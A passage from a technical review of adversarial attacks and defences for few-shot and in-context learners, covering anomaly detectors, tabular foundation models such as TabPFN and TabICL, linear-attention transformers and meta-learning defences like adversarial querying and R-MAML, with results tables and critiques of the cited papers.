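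The attacker knows where each defect is. The probe ranked patches in much the same order as the true distances did, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every product category. But it learned only from normal images, so its predictions for defects are extrapolations. A better substitute might do more damage.

The table gives image-level AUROC on MVTec-AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of products and materials. The attack uses 20 steps with a budget of 8/255.

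| Detector | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 96.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Undefended, attacked | 20.8% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Defended, clean | 96.4% | 96.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Defended, attacked | 65.1% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 82.6% |

Under attack, the undefended one-shot detector ranked a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one about 79% of the time. It was unclear whether more support images helped, because the results varied by two or three points between random seeds. Its AUROC under attack was also far below 50% on two other benchmarks, at 21% to 25% on VisA and 30% to 34% on MPDD.

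These figures are for an attacker who alters every test image, raising the scores of normal images and lowering those of defective ones. An attacker who only wanted to get defective products past inspection would leave the normal images unchanged, so the AUROC would fall less.

### What the defence recovers

The defence has two parts, and neither retrains the encoder. *PatchShift* scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted by a random amount of up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score. DINOv2 divides images into a fixed grid of 14-pixel patches, so a shift disrupts a perturbation designed for the original grid. *FeaturePurifier* is a small network that maps perturbed features back towards clean ones. It trains on the support images, using copies with random noise and copies attacked with PGD.

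At four shots on MVTec-AD, FeaturePurifier alone gave an AUROC of 78.4% under attack, PatchShift alone 53.7%, and the two together 76.2%. PatchShift still helps to locate the defect. Khan and Krawczyk measured this by per-region overlap, which rose from 52.8% with FeaturePurifier alone to 64.4% with both.

More support images help the defended detector considerably, probably because they give FeaturePurifier more to learn from. But the figures in the table come from an attack that does not account for the defence. An adaptive attack, which computed its gradient through FeaturePurifier and averaged it over ten random shifts, lowered the four-shot AUROC from 76.2% to 67.1%.

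On VisA, the adaptive attack left 62.5%, slightly more than the 61.8% left by the ordinary one. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so the adaptive attack was probably not the strongest possible. Under ordinary PGD on MVTec-AD, the few-shot defence scored 76.2%, while PatchGuard, a detector adversarially trained on the full set of normal images, scored 68.3%. Under the adaptive attack, the few-shot defence scored about the same as PatchGuard did under the ordinary one. PatchGuard did better on the other two benchmarks, by 14 points on VisA and 11 on MPDD.

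### Which changes to a table row are feasible

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers that classify rows of a table. TabPFN learned from large numbers of artificial tables. The user supplies labelled rows as context, together with the rows to classify, and the model predicts without changing its weights. The context can hold thousands of rows, not just the one or five examples of a few-shot task, but the model still adapts in a single pass.

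Pixels can change independently, while the entries in a row often can't. Suppose a loan record contains an amount of 12,000, a term of 36 months and an interest-free monthly payment of 333.33. Several kinds of limit apply:

- The term may have to be 36 or 60 months, with nothing in between.
- The number of past loans must be a whole number, so a change from 2 to 2.4 has to become 2 or 3.
- The payment must equal the amount divided by the term. If the attacker lowers the amount to 10,800, the payment must fall to 300.
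- The number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts.

An attack that ignores these limits can produce a row that no real applicant could have, and a simple check would reject it.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used attacks that respect such rules. The first, CAPGD, is a version of PGD. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule, and subtracts the penalties from the loss that the attacker maximises. For the payment rule, a suitable penalty is the absolute difference between the payment and the amount divided by the term. After each step, CAPGD repairs the row so that it obeys the rules again, for example by recalculating the payment.

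The second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD and then a slower genetic search called MOEVA. The search keeps a population of altered rows and favours those that reduce the probability of the correct class, stay close to the original and break no rules. Because the search doesn't use gradients, it also works on decision trees.

A row that obeys the rules is consistent, but the attacker may still be unable to produce it. For example, the owner of a phishing site can change its address more easily than a hospital patient can change a blood test result.

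### How well tabular models withstand the attack

Djilani and colleagues used three datasets. LCLD contains credit applications, with 28 features and 9 rules. URL contains legitimate and phishing web addresses, with 63 features and 14 rules. WIDS contains intensive-care records, with 186 features and 31 rules. The attacker knew the weights and the context, and could change an input by a distance of up to 0.5 in the features' own scale, which is not comparable with a pixel budget.

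The table gives recall, the share of rows in the positive class that the model labels correctly. STG is a neural network for tabular data, and XGBoost is a widely used decision-tree method. Both were trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | STG | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | None | 59.7% | 59.6% | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| LCLD | CAPGD | 22.4% | 18.5% | 56.1% | – |
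| LCLD | CAA | 9.0% | 10.2% | 52.6% | 10.3% |
| URL | None | 97.1% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| URL | CAPGD | 47.6% | 82.9% | 71.5% | – |
| URL | CAA | 25.2% | 20.2% | 56.9% | 16.3% |
| WIDS | None | 70.7% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| WIDS | CAPGD | 49.2% | 38.2% | 64.2% | – |
| WIDS | CAA | 30.8% | 30.5% | 63.6% | 35.7% |

Under CAA, TabPFNv2 kept a higher recall than four of the seven conventional models on both LCLD and URL, and a higher recall than two of them on WIDS. Learning from context therefore doesn't seem to make a model unusually vulnerable. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones, which is true when they are compared with STG but not with every conventional model.

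TabICL's results on URL show the danger of relying on one gradient attack. The model kept 82.9% recall under CAPGD but only 20.2% once the genetic search was added. Altered rows computed on RLN, a conventional neural network, reduced its recall further, to 17.5%. Recall on URL also more than halved when Djilani and colleagues extended the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds. The figures in the table come from 100 rounds.

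By contrast, doubling the distance budget from 0.5 to 1.0 hardly changed the results on LCLD and URL, so the rules or the search itself may limit the attacker more than the distance budget does.

Djilani and colleagues tried contexts of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows and found that more context did not reliably protect the models. As the context grew, recall under CAA rose slightly for TabPFNv2 on URL and WIDS and for TabICL on URL, but fell sharply for TabPFNv2 on LCLD.

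### Attacking without the exact context

An attacker may have the public model but not the victim's labelled rows. To test this case, Djilani and colleagues computed CAA attacks with a different context and ran the altered rows through the original model. The table gives the victim's recall.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Attacker has a tenth of the context | Attacker has other rows from the same source | Attacker has the exact context |
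|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 59.6% | 46.0% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6% | 43.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 97.0% | 62.2% | – | 25.4% |
| URL, TabICL | 96.7% | 53.5% | – | 20.3% |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 70.5% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 75.5% | 50.4% | 40.3% | 30.5% |

On WIDS, attacks on TabPFNv2 worked nearly as well with other rows from the same source as with the exact context. On LCLD and URL, the attack was much weaker without the exact context but still did considerable damage. The paper's results for LCLD contradict its discussion, which reports that the other rows worked better than the exact context.

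Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an attacker who had access to neither the victim model's weights nor its context. They trained a small neural network to imitate the victim's output probabilities, used 50 steps of momentum PGD on that network to alter rows, and gave the altered rows to the victim. The victims were TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, each given 2,000 labelled rows from one of two network-security datasets. The models were almost perfect on clean rows.

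On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, the attack changed more of TabPFN-2.5's predictions than random noise of the same size did. The gap was 54.3 percentage points at ε = 0.3, where ε is measured in standard deviations of each feature. The attack targeted only rows that TabPFN-2.5 had classified correctly, so at least 54% of the model's correct answers became wrong. XGBoost was about equally vulnerable, with a maximum gap of 52.0 points at ε = 0.1.

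TabICL behaved differently on CIC-IDS2017, a set of ordinary network traffic. The gap between the attack and noise alone was 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 but only 0.6 at ε = 0.5, where noise caused almost as many errors as the attack. Without the noise comparison, the optimisation would have seemed responsible for the errors at the larger budget.

Nassiri and colleagues report that the imitation agreed with the victim on 98% to 99% of clean rows. This is weaker evidence of a good imitation than it seems, because two classifiers that are each 99% accurate on a two-class task must agree on at least 98% of rows. Nassiri and colleagues also let the attacker change every feature and enforced no rules linking the features, so many altered rows may not correspond to any possible traffic.

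### Defending a tabular model by changing its context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. The first was adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights on attacked rows. The second, *adversarial in-context learning* (AICL), leaves the weights alone and alters the context:

1. Divide the labelled rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four parts as context.
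3. Replace those rows with the attacked versions and keep their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the remaining parts, then repeat for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the clean version of each row so that no change exceeds the budget.

The defender used a budget of 0.3, smaller than the attacker's 0.5. The table gives recall under CAA when the defender also used CAA.

| Dataset and model | No defence | Fine-tuning | AICL |
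|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| URL, TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

AICL helped much more than fine-tuning in every case, and overall accuracy on clean rows fell by about two points at most. But the defender needs a strong attack to build the context. When the defender built TabPFNv2's context for URL with CAPGD alone, the model kept 94.7% recall under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. The best adversarially trained conventional model also did better than AICL on each dataset, with 69.9% on LCLD, 91.8% on URL and 66.6% on WIDS.

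The procedure closely resembles the swap attack, which also puts adversarial examples into the support set with correct labels, yet the swap attack reduces accuracy. One likely reason is that the swap attack's victim averaged the features of each class, so a few displaced examples moved the prototype. A transformer given thousands of rows can draw a more flexible boundary and learn that rows near an attacked example belong to that example's class.

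Djilani and colleagues cite a related finding by Yu and colleagues that retrieving relevant examples for each input made a language model more robust to altered inputs but could make it more vulnerable to altered examples. Yu and colleagues' defence adds adversarially perturbed samples to the pool of examples, much as AICL does.

### In-context regression, where the attack has an exact solution

For a simplified transformer, the worst perturbation can be written down without a search. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. It receives M examples (x_i, y_i), whose labels are a weighted sum of the features, and must predict the value for x*. After training on many such tasks, its prediction is

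ŷ = ŵ · x*, where ŵ = Wᵀ(y₁x₁ + … + y_M x_M)/M.

W is a matrix fixed in training. The adapted model is therefore an ordinary linear predictor, and ŵ plays the part of ψ. If the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the largest possible change in the prediction is

ε × (sum of the absolute entries of ŵ).

As with the linear classifiers earlier, the attacker reaches it by following the signs of the weights.

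Anwar and colleagues used 20 features and drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution. The absolute weights add up to about 16, and a typical label has a size of about 4.5. If the model has found the true weights, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift the prediction by 1.6, whereas random changes of the same size would typically shift it by 0.45.

Anwar and colleagues attacked the examples, not the query. They proved that an attacker can make this transformer give any answer by replacing a single example. Each example enters the formula through the product y_i x_i, so one example with a large enough label can outweigh all the others. They put no limit on the size of the change, whereas a query attacker with a fixed budget can shift the answer only by a limited amount.

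Whether more examples help depends on which answer counts as correct. A slightly altered photograph of a frog still shows the same species, so its label doesn't change. But in linear regression, changing the features changes the true value. A model with perfect weights would predict the new value exactly, yet its answer would still be 1.6 away from the original label. Extra examples can reduce errors in the weights, but they can't remove the sensitivity that comes from the task.

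### Robust classification from clean examples

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, asked whether robustness learned in pretraining carries over to new tasks. They trained a one-layer linear transformer on many classification tasks with clean examples and perturbed queries. Their analysis suggests that the model can then adapt robustly to a new task from clean examples alone, by relying on the task's robust features.

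*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extended this to deeper transformers and proved how close they come to the best possible classifier. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

A two-feature example shows what the transformer has to learn. In class +1, the first feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. In class −1, the means are negated and the standard deviations are the same. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. The second feature gets a large weight because it varies so little, but a small perturbation to it can then change the classifier's output a lot.

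The best robust classifier adds a constant τ to every variance before dividing. For a perturbation of length 0.3, τ is 0.30 and the weights become 0.77 and 0.65.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 33% |
| 0.77 and 0.65 | 88% | 78% |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points here, and any classifier that reaches the best robust accuracy must lose some clean accuracy.

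In Kumano's setting, every task has the same means and variances but a different random rotation of the features. The transformer infers the rotation from the examples, while the right τ is the same for all tasks and can be learned in pretraining. Kumano proved that a deep enough transformer, adversarially pretrained on T tasks and given N clean examples of a new one, exceeds the minimum robust error by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N). More examples lower this bound, but it approaches zero only if the number of pretraining tasks grows too.

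With standard pretraining, the robust error generally stays above the minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. The exception is when all the useful features have the same variance, because adding τ then changes only the length of the weight vector. Clean prediction needs only one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, but robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of features.

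Kumano also used photographs to test six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Each task had two classes that had not appeared in pretraining, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
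| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by 25 points on Tiny ImageNet and 39 points on Caltech-256. However, the resulting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was hardly better than guessing and varied by about two points between runs. The proofs assume normally distributed data and tasks that all share the same means and variances. Photographs and real tasks do not meet these assumptions, so the proofs do not cover these tests.

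## Training learners to withstand perturbed queries

Undefended few-shot learners fail because small pixel changes greatly alter their features. Meta-training largely determines this sensitivity, so most defences modify meta-training. They use *adversarial training*, which attacks the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The attack can target an episode's support images, its queries or both. Adversarial training can also use all the meta-training classes at once instead of episodes. Researchers have tried each of these options and disagree about which works best.

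All figures below are for 5-way tasks. Unless stated otherwise, the test attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

### ADML: crossing clean and perturbed data

The first attempt was ADML, the variant of MAML that Yin and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each practice task, the training program does the following:

1. Make perturbed copies of the support images and the queries with the one-step FGSM attack.
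2. Adapt the shared weights twice, once to the clean support images and once to the perturbed ones. This gives two separate classifiers.
3. Test the classifier adapted to clean images on perturbed queries, and the one adapted to perturbed images on clean queries.
4. Adjust the shared weights to reduce both losses.

The crossing in step 3 is meant to find starting weights that suit both clean and perturbed images. Yin and colleagues compared ADML with a version that simply mixes the two kinds of images in both loops. On 5-shot miniImageNet with ε = 2, the mixed version's accuracy was 57.13% on clean queries and 41.65% on perturbed ones, while ADML's was 59.38% and 57.03%.

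ADML's own results suggest that these figures overstate its robustness. On 5-shot CIFAR-100, it scored 69.90% on clean queries, 59.15% at ε = 0.2 and 65.68% at ε = 2. An attacker with the larger budget can make every change that the smaller one allows, so a good attack should do at least as much damage at ε = 2. But FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget, and ADML had trained on FGSM images with ε = 2, so it had probably learned to cope with that particular kind of image.

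The mixed version showed a similar effect. After adapting to perturbed support images from CIFAR-100, it classified 58.92% of perturbed queries correctly but only 48.37% of clean ones. Perturbation should not make a picture easier to classify, so this looks like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers.

The version that Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt scored 18.49% under PGD on 5-shot miniImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 47.75%, well below the original's 59.38%, so the two versions differed in more than the test attack.

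### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues perturbed only the queries. Their method, *adversarial querying*, puts the query attack inside meta-training. With θ for the shared weights and g_θ for the adaptation procedure that uses them, the objective is

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(f(x* + δ, g_θ(x, y)), y*)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The average is over practice tasks and their queries. The maximum inside the brackets is the query attack from earlier in this reference. Each round of training has four steps:

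1. Draw a support set and some queries.
2. Adapt the learner to the clean support set.
3. Perturb the queries to maximise the adapted classifier's loss.
4. Adjust the shared weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed queries, tracing the error back through the adaptation.

The method works with any learner that can be trained on episodes. An attack with n steps multiplies the number of gradient computations by n + 1, but the measured slowdown was smaller. An epoch took 1.4 times as long for ProtoNets, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet.

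| Learner with adversarial querying | miniImageNet 5-shot, clean | miniImageNet 5-shot, robust | CIFAR-FS 5-shot, clean | CIFAR-FS 5-shot, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 33.45% | 23.07% | – | – |
| ProtoNet | 52.04% | 27.99% | 63.53% | 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.71% | 28.08% | 71.07% | 43.79% |

Without a defence, the last three learners scored 0.00% under this attack. The improvement is large, but R2-D2 lost 15 points of clean accuracy on miniImageNet, and the attack still changed 46% of its correct answers to wrong ones. One NeurIPS reviewer of Goldblum and colleagues' paper thought that such a large loss of clean accuracy made the method much less useful in practice.

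The head affected robustness only once the backbone was defended. With R2-D2's backbone on 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.52% for ridge regression, 28.39% for prototypes and 24.68% for an SVM. Goldblum and colleagues took this as a sign that ridge regression suits robust learners better than an SVM, but did not explain why.

They also tested two defences that avoid adversarial training by cleaning up each query before an ordinary R2-D2 classifies it. One uses an image generator, and the other uses denoising and super-resolution. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS they reached 28.05% and 23.00% robust accuracy, far below the 44.80% from adversarial querying. Adding layers that denoise the features of an adversarially queried learner made no difference to robust accuracy on miniImageNet (31.14%).

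### Why perturbing the support images adds nothing

Goldblum and colleagues tried perturbing both the support images and the queries while meta-training MAML. The last column shows the results when the learner also adapted to attacked support images during the test.

| Benchmark (5-shot) | Images perturbed in meta-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after adversarial adaptation |
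|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | Queries | 33.45% | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| miniImageNet | Queries and support | 29.98% | 22.55% | 23.03% |
| Omniglot | Queries | 97.27% | 95.85% | 96.14% |
| Omniglot | Queries and support | 95.61% | 77.73% | 95.65% |

On Omniglot, perturbing both the support and query sets during training produced a learner less robust than an undefended MAML, which scored 82.28%. Several reviewers asked why and thought the paper did not explain the result well.

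The last column suggests an answer. Meta-training finds shared weights that work well after a particular kind of adaptation. If the program perturbs the support images, it finds weights that become robust after adapting to *perturbed* images. In the test, the learner adapts to clean images instead and is much less robust. When it adapts to perturbed images again, accuracy rises from 77.73% to 95.65%.

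Perturbing only the queries avoids this mismatch. The loss in step 4 then measures exactly what the defender wants to reduce. Attacking the support images as well doubles the number of attacks that the program has to compute, for no benefit against this attacker. (A support attacker is a different matter, since the learner then does adapt to perturbed images.)

### Why adapting to attacked images cannot rescue an ordinary MAML

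If adaptation alone could make a model robust, developers could use any existing model and skip the compute-intensive meta-training. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by attacking the support images with seven steps of PGD while an ordinary MAML model adapted to them. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, and clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%.

The learner takes ten small gradient steps on 25 images. These steps are enough to teach it to choose between five classes, but they change the backbone too little to undo a sensitivity acquired throughout meta-training. The learner can also fit the attacked versions of those 25 images without becoming robust to perturbations of other images. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) cites a proof that robust generalisation needs more data than ordinary generalisation, whereas a few-shot task supplies only one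 or five images per class. Meta-training is a much better stage for learning robust features because the 64 meta-training classes of miniImageNet contain 38,400 images.

In ordinary transfer learning, high robustness still requires adversarial training while the model adapts to its new task, according to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025). The same reasoning explains this apparent conflict, because those tasks usually come with far more images than a support set.

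Attacking the support images did not improve robust accuracy, even with a robust backbone. Subramanya and Pirsiavash fitted a linear head to one image per class and got 19.56% robust accuracy with clean images, 18.83% with images attacked for seven steps, and 19.01% with images attacked for 20 steps.

### Why it helps to adapt only the last layer

A MAML model can lose robustness during adaptation. Even if meta-training made the backbone insensitive to small pixel changes, the loss on clean support images doesn't penalize sensitivity, so each adaptation step can increase it again.

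Goldblum and colleagues cite an earlier finding that retraining a network's early layers impairs its robustness, while retraining only the later ones largely preserves it. To prevent this loss, they let an adversarially queried MAML adapt only its last layer, in both meta-training and the test. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%. R2-D2, MetaOptNet and ProtoNets already have this protection because they freeze the backbone during adaptation.

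### R-MAML: weighting the clean and robust losses

Adversarial querying trains on perturbed queries alone, which is one reason why clean accuracy falls so far. Wang and colleagues kept both kinds of query. In the outer loop, their R-MAML minimises

loss on clean queries + γ × loss on perturbed queries.

They used γ = 0.2, so the clean loss counted five times as much. Adversarial querying corresponds to making γ infinite.

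The table gives their results on 1-shot miniImageNet. The training and test attacks both used a budget of only 2/255, and the test attack had ten steps, so these figures are not comparable with the ones above.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
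| R-MAML, one-step training attack | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |
| R-MAML, adapting only the head | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |
| R-MAML with contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% | – |

R-MAML gave up 2 points of robust accuracy for 11.3 points of clean accuracy. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many queries an attacker perturbs. If the share is q, overall accuracy is

- 40.9 − 18.0q for R-MAML
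- 29.6 − 4.7q for adversarial querying.

The two are equal at q = 0.85, so R-MAML gives more correct answers unless attackers perturb more than 85% of the queries. By the same calculation, R-MAML beats undefended MAML when attackers perturb more than about 12%. A defender who cares most about the attacked queries, for example because those are the ones that cause harm, may still prefer adversarial querying.

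The version with contrastive learning beats adversarial querying on both measures, so it avoids the choice. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture and different features for different pictures. Wang and colleagues used cropped and rotated pictures as the altered versions, along with the attacked pictures the program had already computed.

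R-MAML did as well when trained with a one-step attack as with a ten-step one, although ADML had also trained with a one-step attack, FGSM, and failed. Wang and colleagues used a small perturbation budget and started each attack from a random point within it. Either choice may make it harder for the learner to specialise in one kind of perturbation. They also checked the result with a multi-step attack.

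Their results support perturbing only the queries. Perturbing the support images as well gave nearly the same robust accuracy at every budget up to 10/255. Adapting to attacked support images at test time changed R-MAML's robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.3 points. However, adapting only the head left robust accuracy unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The advantage that Goldblum and colleagues found for head-only adaptation may therefore depend on the budget, the number of examples or the way the two losses are weighted.

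### Is meta-learning necessary?

All these methods train on episodes. Robust transfer instead adversarially trains the backbone as an ordinary classifier, then fits only the head to each task.

Goldblum and colleagues found that robust transfer learning worked less well than adversarial querying. On 5-shot miniImageNet, R2-D2's accuracy under attack was 25.33% with robust transfer and 31.52% with adversarial querying. The other three learners showed similar gaps of 5 to 6 points. When the attack used 20 random starts, the gap for R2-D2 widened to 10.6 points. Clean accuracy was also lower with robust transfer, at 39.13% compared with 57.87% for adversarial querying. A NeurIPS reviewer found this puzzling, because transfer learning does well on ordinary few-shot tasks, and asked whether a larger backbone would change the result.

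Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried larger backbones and reached the opposite conclusion. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and added two improvements.

The first is *weight averaging*. The program keeps a second copy of the backbone's weights and, after every training step, replaces it with 0.999 times itself plus 0.001 times the current weights. The learner uses this smoothed copy at test time.

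The second is a head that they call the *calibrated nearest centroid* classifier. A single photograph may be a poor guide to its class, whereas the meta-training classes have hundreds of images each and hence reliable centres. The head therefore pulls the features z of a support image towards the m nearest of those centres:

calibrated centre = (z + sum of the m nearest centres) / (m + 1).

They used m = 2. If the features of a frog photograph are (4, 1) and the two nearest centres are (2, 2) and (3, 3), the calibrated centre is the average of all three, (3, 2). With several support images per class, the head calibrates each one and averages the results. It then gives a query the label of the centre whose direction is closest to that of the query's features.

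The table gives robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, all with a ResNet-18. The tieredImageNet dataset is a larger relative of miniImageNet.

| Benchmark | Adversarial querying | Robust transfer, linear head | Robust transfer, calibrated centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 32.18% | 30.63% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-FS | 34.24% | 31.60% | 39.13% |
| CUB (birds) | 37.10% | 37.06% | 44.33% |
| tieredImageNet | 43.73% | 40.30% | 44.64% |

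Robust transfer's lead over adversarial querying comes from the calibrated head. With a plain linear head, robust transfer never beat adversarial querying, even with weight averaging. On miniImageNet the lead also depends on weight averaging, without which the calibrated method scored 30.42%, below adversarial querying's 32.18%. An episodic learner's weights can also be averaged, and the centres of the meta-training classes can be computed with any backbone, so a fairer test would add both improvements to adversarial querying.

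The CIFAR-FS comparison has another problem. Adversarial querying scored 34.24% in Subramanya and Pirsiavash's experiments but 44.80% with R2-D2 in the original paper, under the same attack. The original score is higher than the calibrated method's 39.13%. The ResNet-18 version may have suited adversarial querying poorly or needed more tuning.

Results for robust transfer also vary between laboratories. Wang and colleagues tested a four-layer network on 1-shot miniImageNet with a budget of 2/255, and it reached 19.02% robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training. Under the same conditions, Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 28.76% from robust transfer with a linear head and 30.77% with the calibrated head, both higher than the best R-MAML variant at 26.81%.

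These differences between versions of the same method are as large as the differences between methods. The results show that a defence can be competitive without episodes, but not that ordinary training is better. The most consistent evidence for ordinary training comes from very deep networks. With a DenseNet-121 on 5-shot miniImageNet, the calibrated method scored 32.24% and adversarial querying 17.77%. But ordinary training did not save much time. With a large WideResNet, Subramanya and Pirsiavash needed about 90 hours for their method and 100 for adversarial querying, because their method had shorter epochs but needed more of them.

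The choice of head can also reduce the robustness that a robust backbone provides. Distribution calibration, an existing method, trains a classifier on many artificial feature vectors generated around the support images. It improved clean accuracy on 1-shot tasks but cut robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet to 13.97%, compared with 27.96% for a linear head on the same backbone. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that the many clean artificial features bias the classifier's boundaries, so that a small perturbation can cross them.

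### A classifier that ignores its input scores 20%

If five frog species are equally common in a task, a classifier that labels every photograph "tree frog" is 20% accurate, the same as random guessing. No perturbation can change its answers, so its robust accuracy is also 20% at any perturbation budget. A defence on 5-way tasks is useful only if its robust accuracy exceeds 20%.

On 1-shot miniImageNet, several defended learners do not.

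| Learner | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that ignores its input | 20% | 20% |
| ADML, as rebuilt by Goldblum and colleagues | 26.68% | 16.63% |
| R2-D2, robust transfer | 27.88% | 17.72% |
| MAML, adversarial querying | 21.42% | 17.9% |
| ProtoNet, adversarial querying | 33.31% | 17.69% |
| MetaOptNet, adversarial querying | 43.74% | 18.37% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 37.91% | 20.59% |
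| ResNet-18, adversarial querying | 41.48% | 20.52% |
| ResNet-18, calibrated centroid | 44.98% | 21.38% |

The share of accuracy a learner keeps under attack can be misleading on its own. MAML kept 84% of its clean accuracy, a larger share than any other defended learner in the table, but it had learned almost nothing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

A learner with less than 20% accuracy on perturbed queries can still be useful if most queries are clean. MetaOptNet with adversarial querying beats the constant classifier unless attackers perturb more than about 94% of the queries. But this advantage comes from its accuracy on clean queries, which is higher for an undefended MetaOptNet.

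Accuracy under attack is higher with five examples per class. The calibrated method reaches 33.41% on miniImageNet, 13 points above the floor, and R2-D2 reaches 44.80% on CIFAR-FS, 25 points above it. Smaller perturbation budgets help surprisingly little. Even at 2/255, R-MAML reaches only 22.9% on 1-shot miniImageNet, 3 points above the floor.

The floor may also explain a strange result with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a network's predictions for a clean picture and its perturbed version differ. Goldblum and colleagues used it in adversarial querying with R2-D2. On 5-shot miniImageNet, a penalty weight of 1 gave 56.02% clean and 30.96% robust accuracy, and a weight of 3 gave 51.51% and 32.30%. At a weight of 6, both fell sharply, to 34.29% and 22.04%. A classifier that ignores its input incurs no penalty, so too large a weight may push the learner towards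 ignoring its input. A reviewer was not satisfied with this kind of explanation, because in the original work on TRADES a larger weight lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy.

### Certificates for perturbed queries

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds. To get a lower bound from the interval method described earlier, Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced PGD with interval-bound training in the first stage of their method and left the rest unchanged. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with a budget of 8/255, the certified accuracy was 23.25% with the calibrated head and 21.79% with a linear one. The better result is only about 3 points above the 20% certified accuracy of a classifier that ignores its input.

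The bounds are so weak partly because the interval method treats every unit of the network separately. In the small network with two features, p + q and p − q, if each pixel can change by up to 0.06, each feature can change by up to 0.12. If the next layer adds the two features, the result is 2p, which can also change by at most 0.12 because the effects of q cancel. The interval method doesn't account for both features depending on the same q, so it adds their ranges and allows a change of 0.24. Such errors can multiply from layer to layer.

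The guarantee is still useful because it proves that at least some of the robustness is real, which no attack can prove. Subramanya and Pirsiavash present it as a first step and expect stronger verification methods to improve on it.

### Later methods for meta-trained classifiers

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, also abandoned episodes. They started with ordinary adversarial training and made three additions:

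- An auxiliary classifier learns to tell from the features whether a picture has been attacked, so that the features retain this information.
- Training gives more weight to pictures on which the attack is most effective.
- A small network, the feature purifier, learns to turn the features of an attacked picture back into those of the clean one.

The weight in the second addition depends on how much the attack raises the loss and how many of its T steps it needs to change the label. If it needs t steps, that part of the weight is proportional to

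(1 + tanh(4 − 10t/T)) / 2.

With T = 10, an image that fails after one step gets a weight of 0.998, one that fails after four gets 0.5, and one that withstands seven gets 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on the images that fail after the fewest steps.

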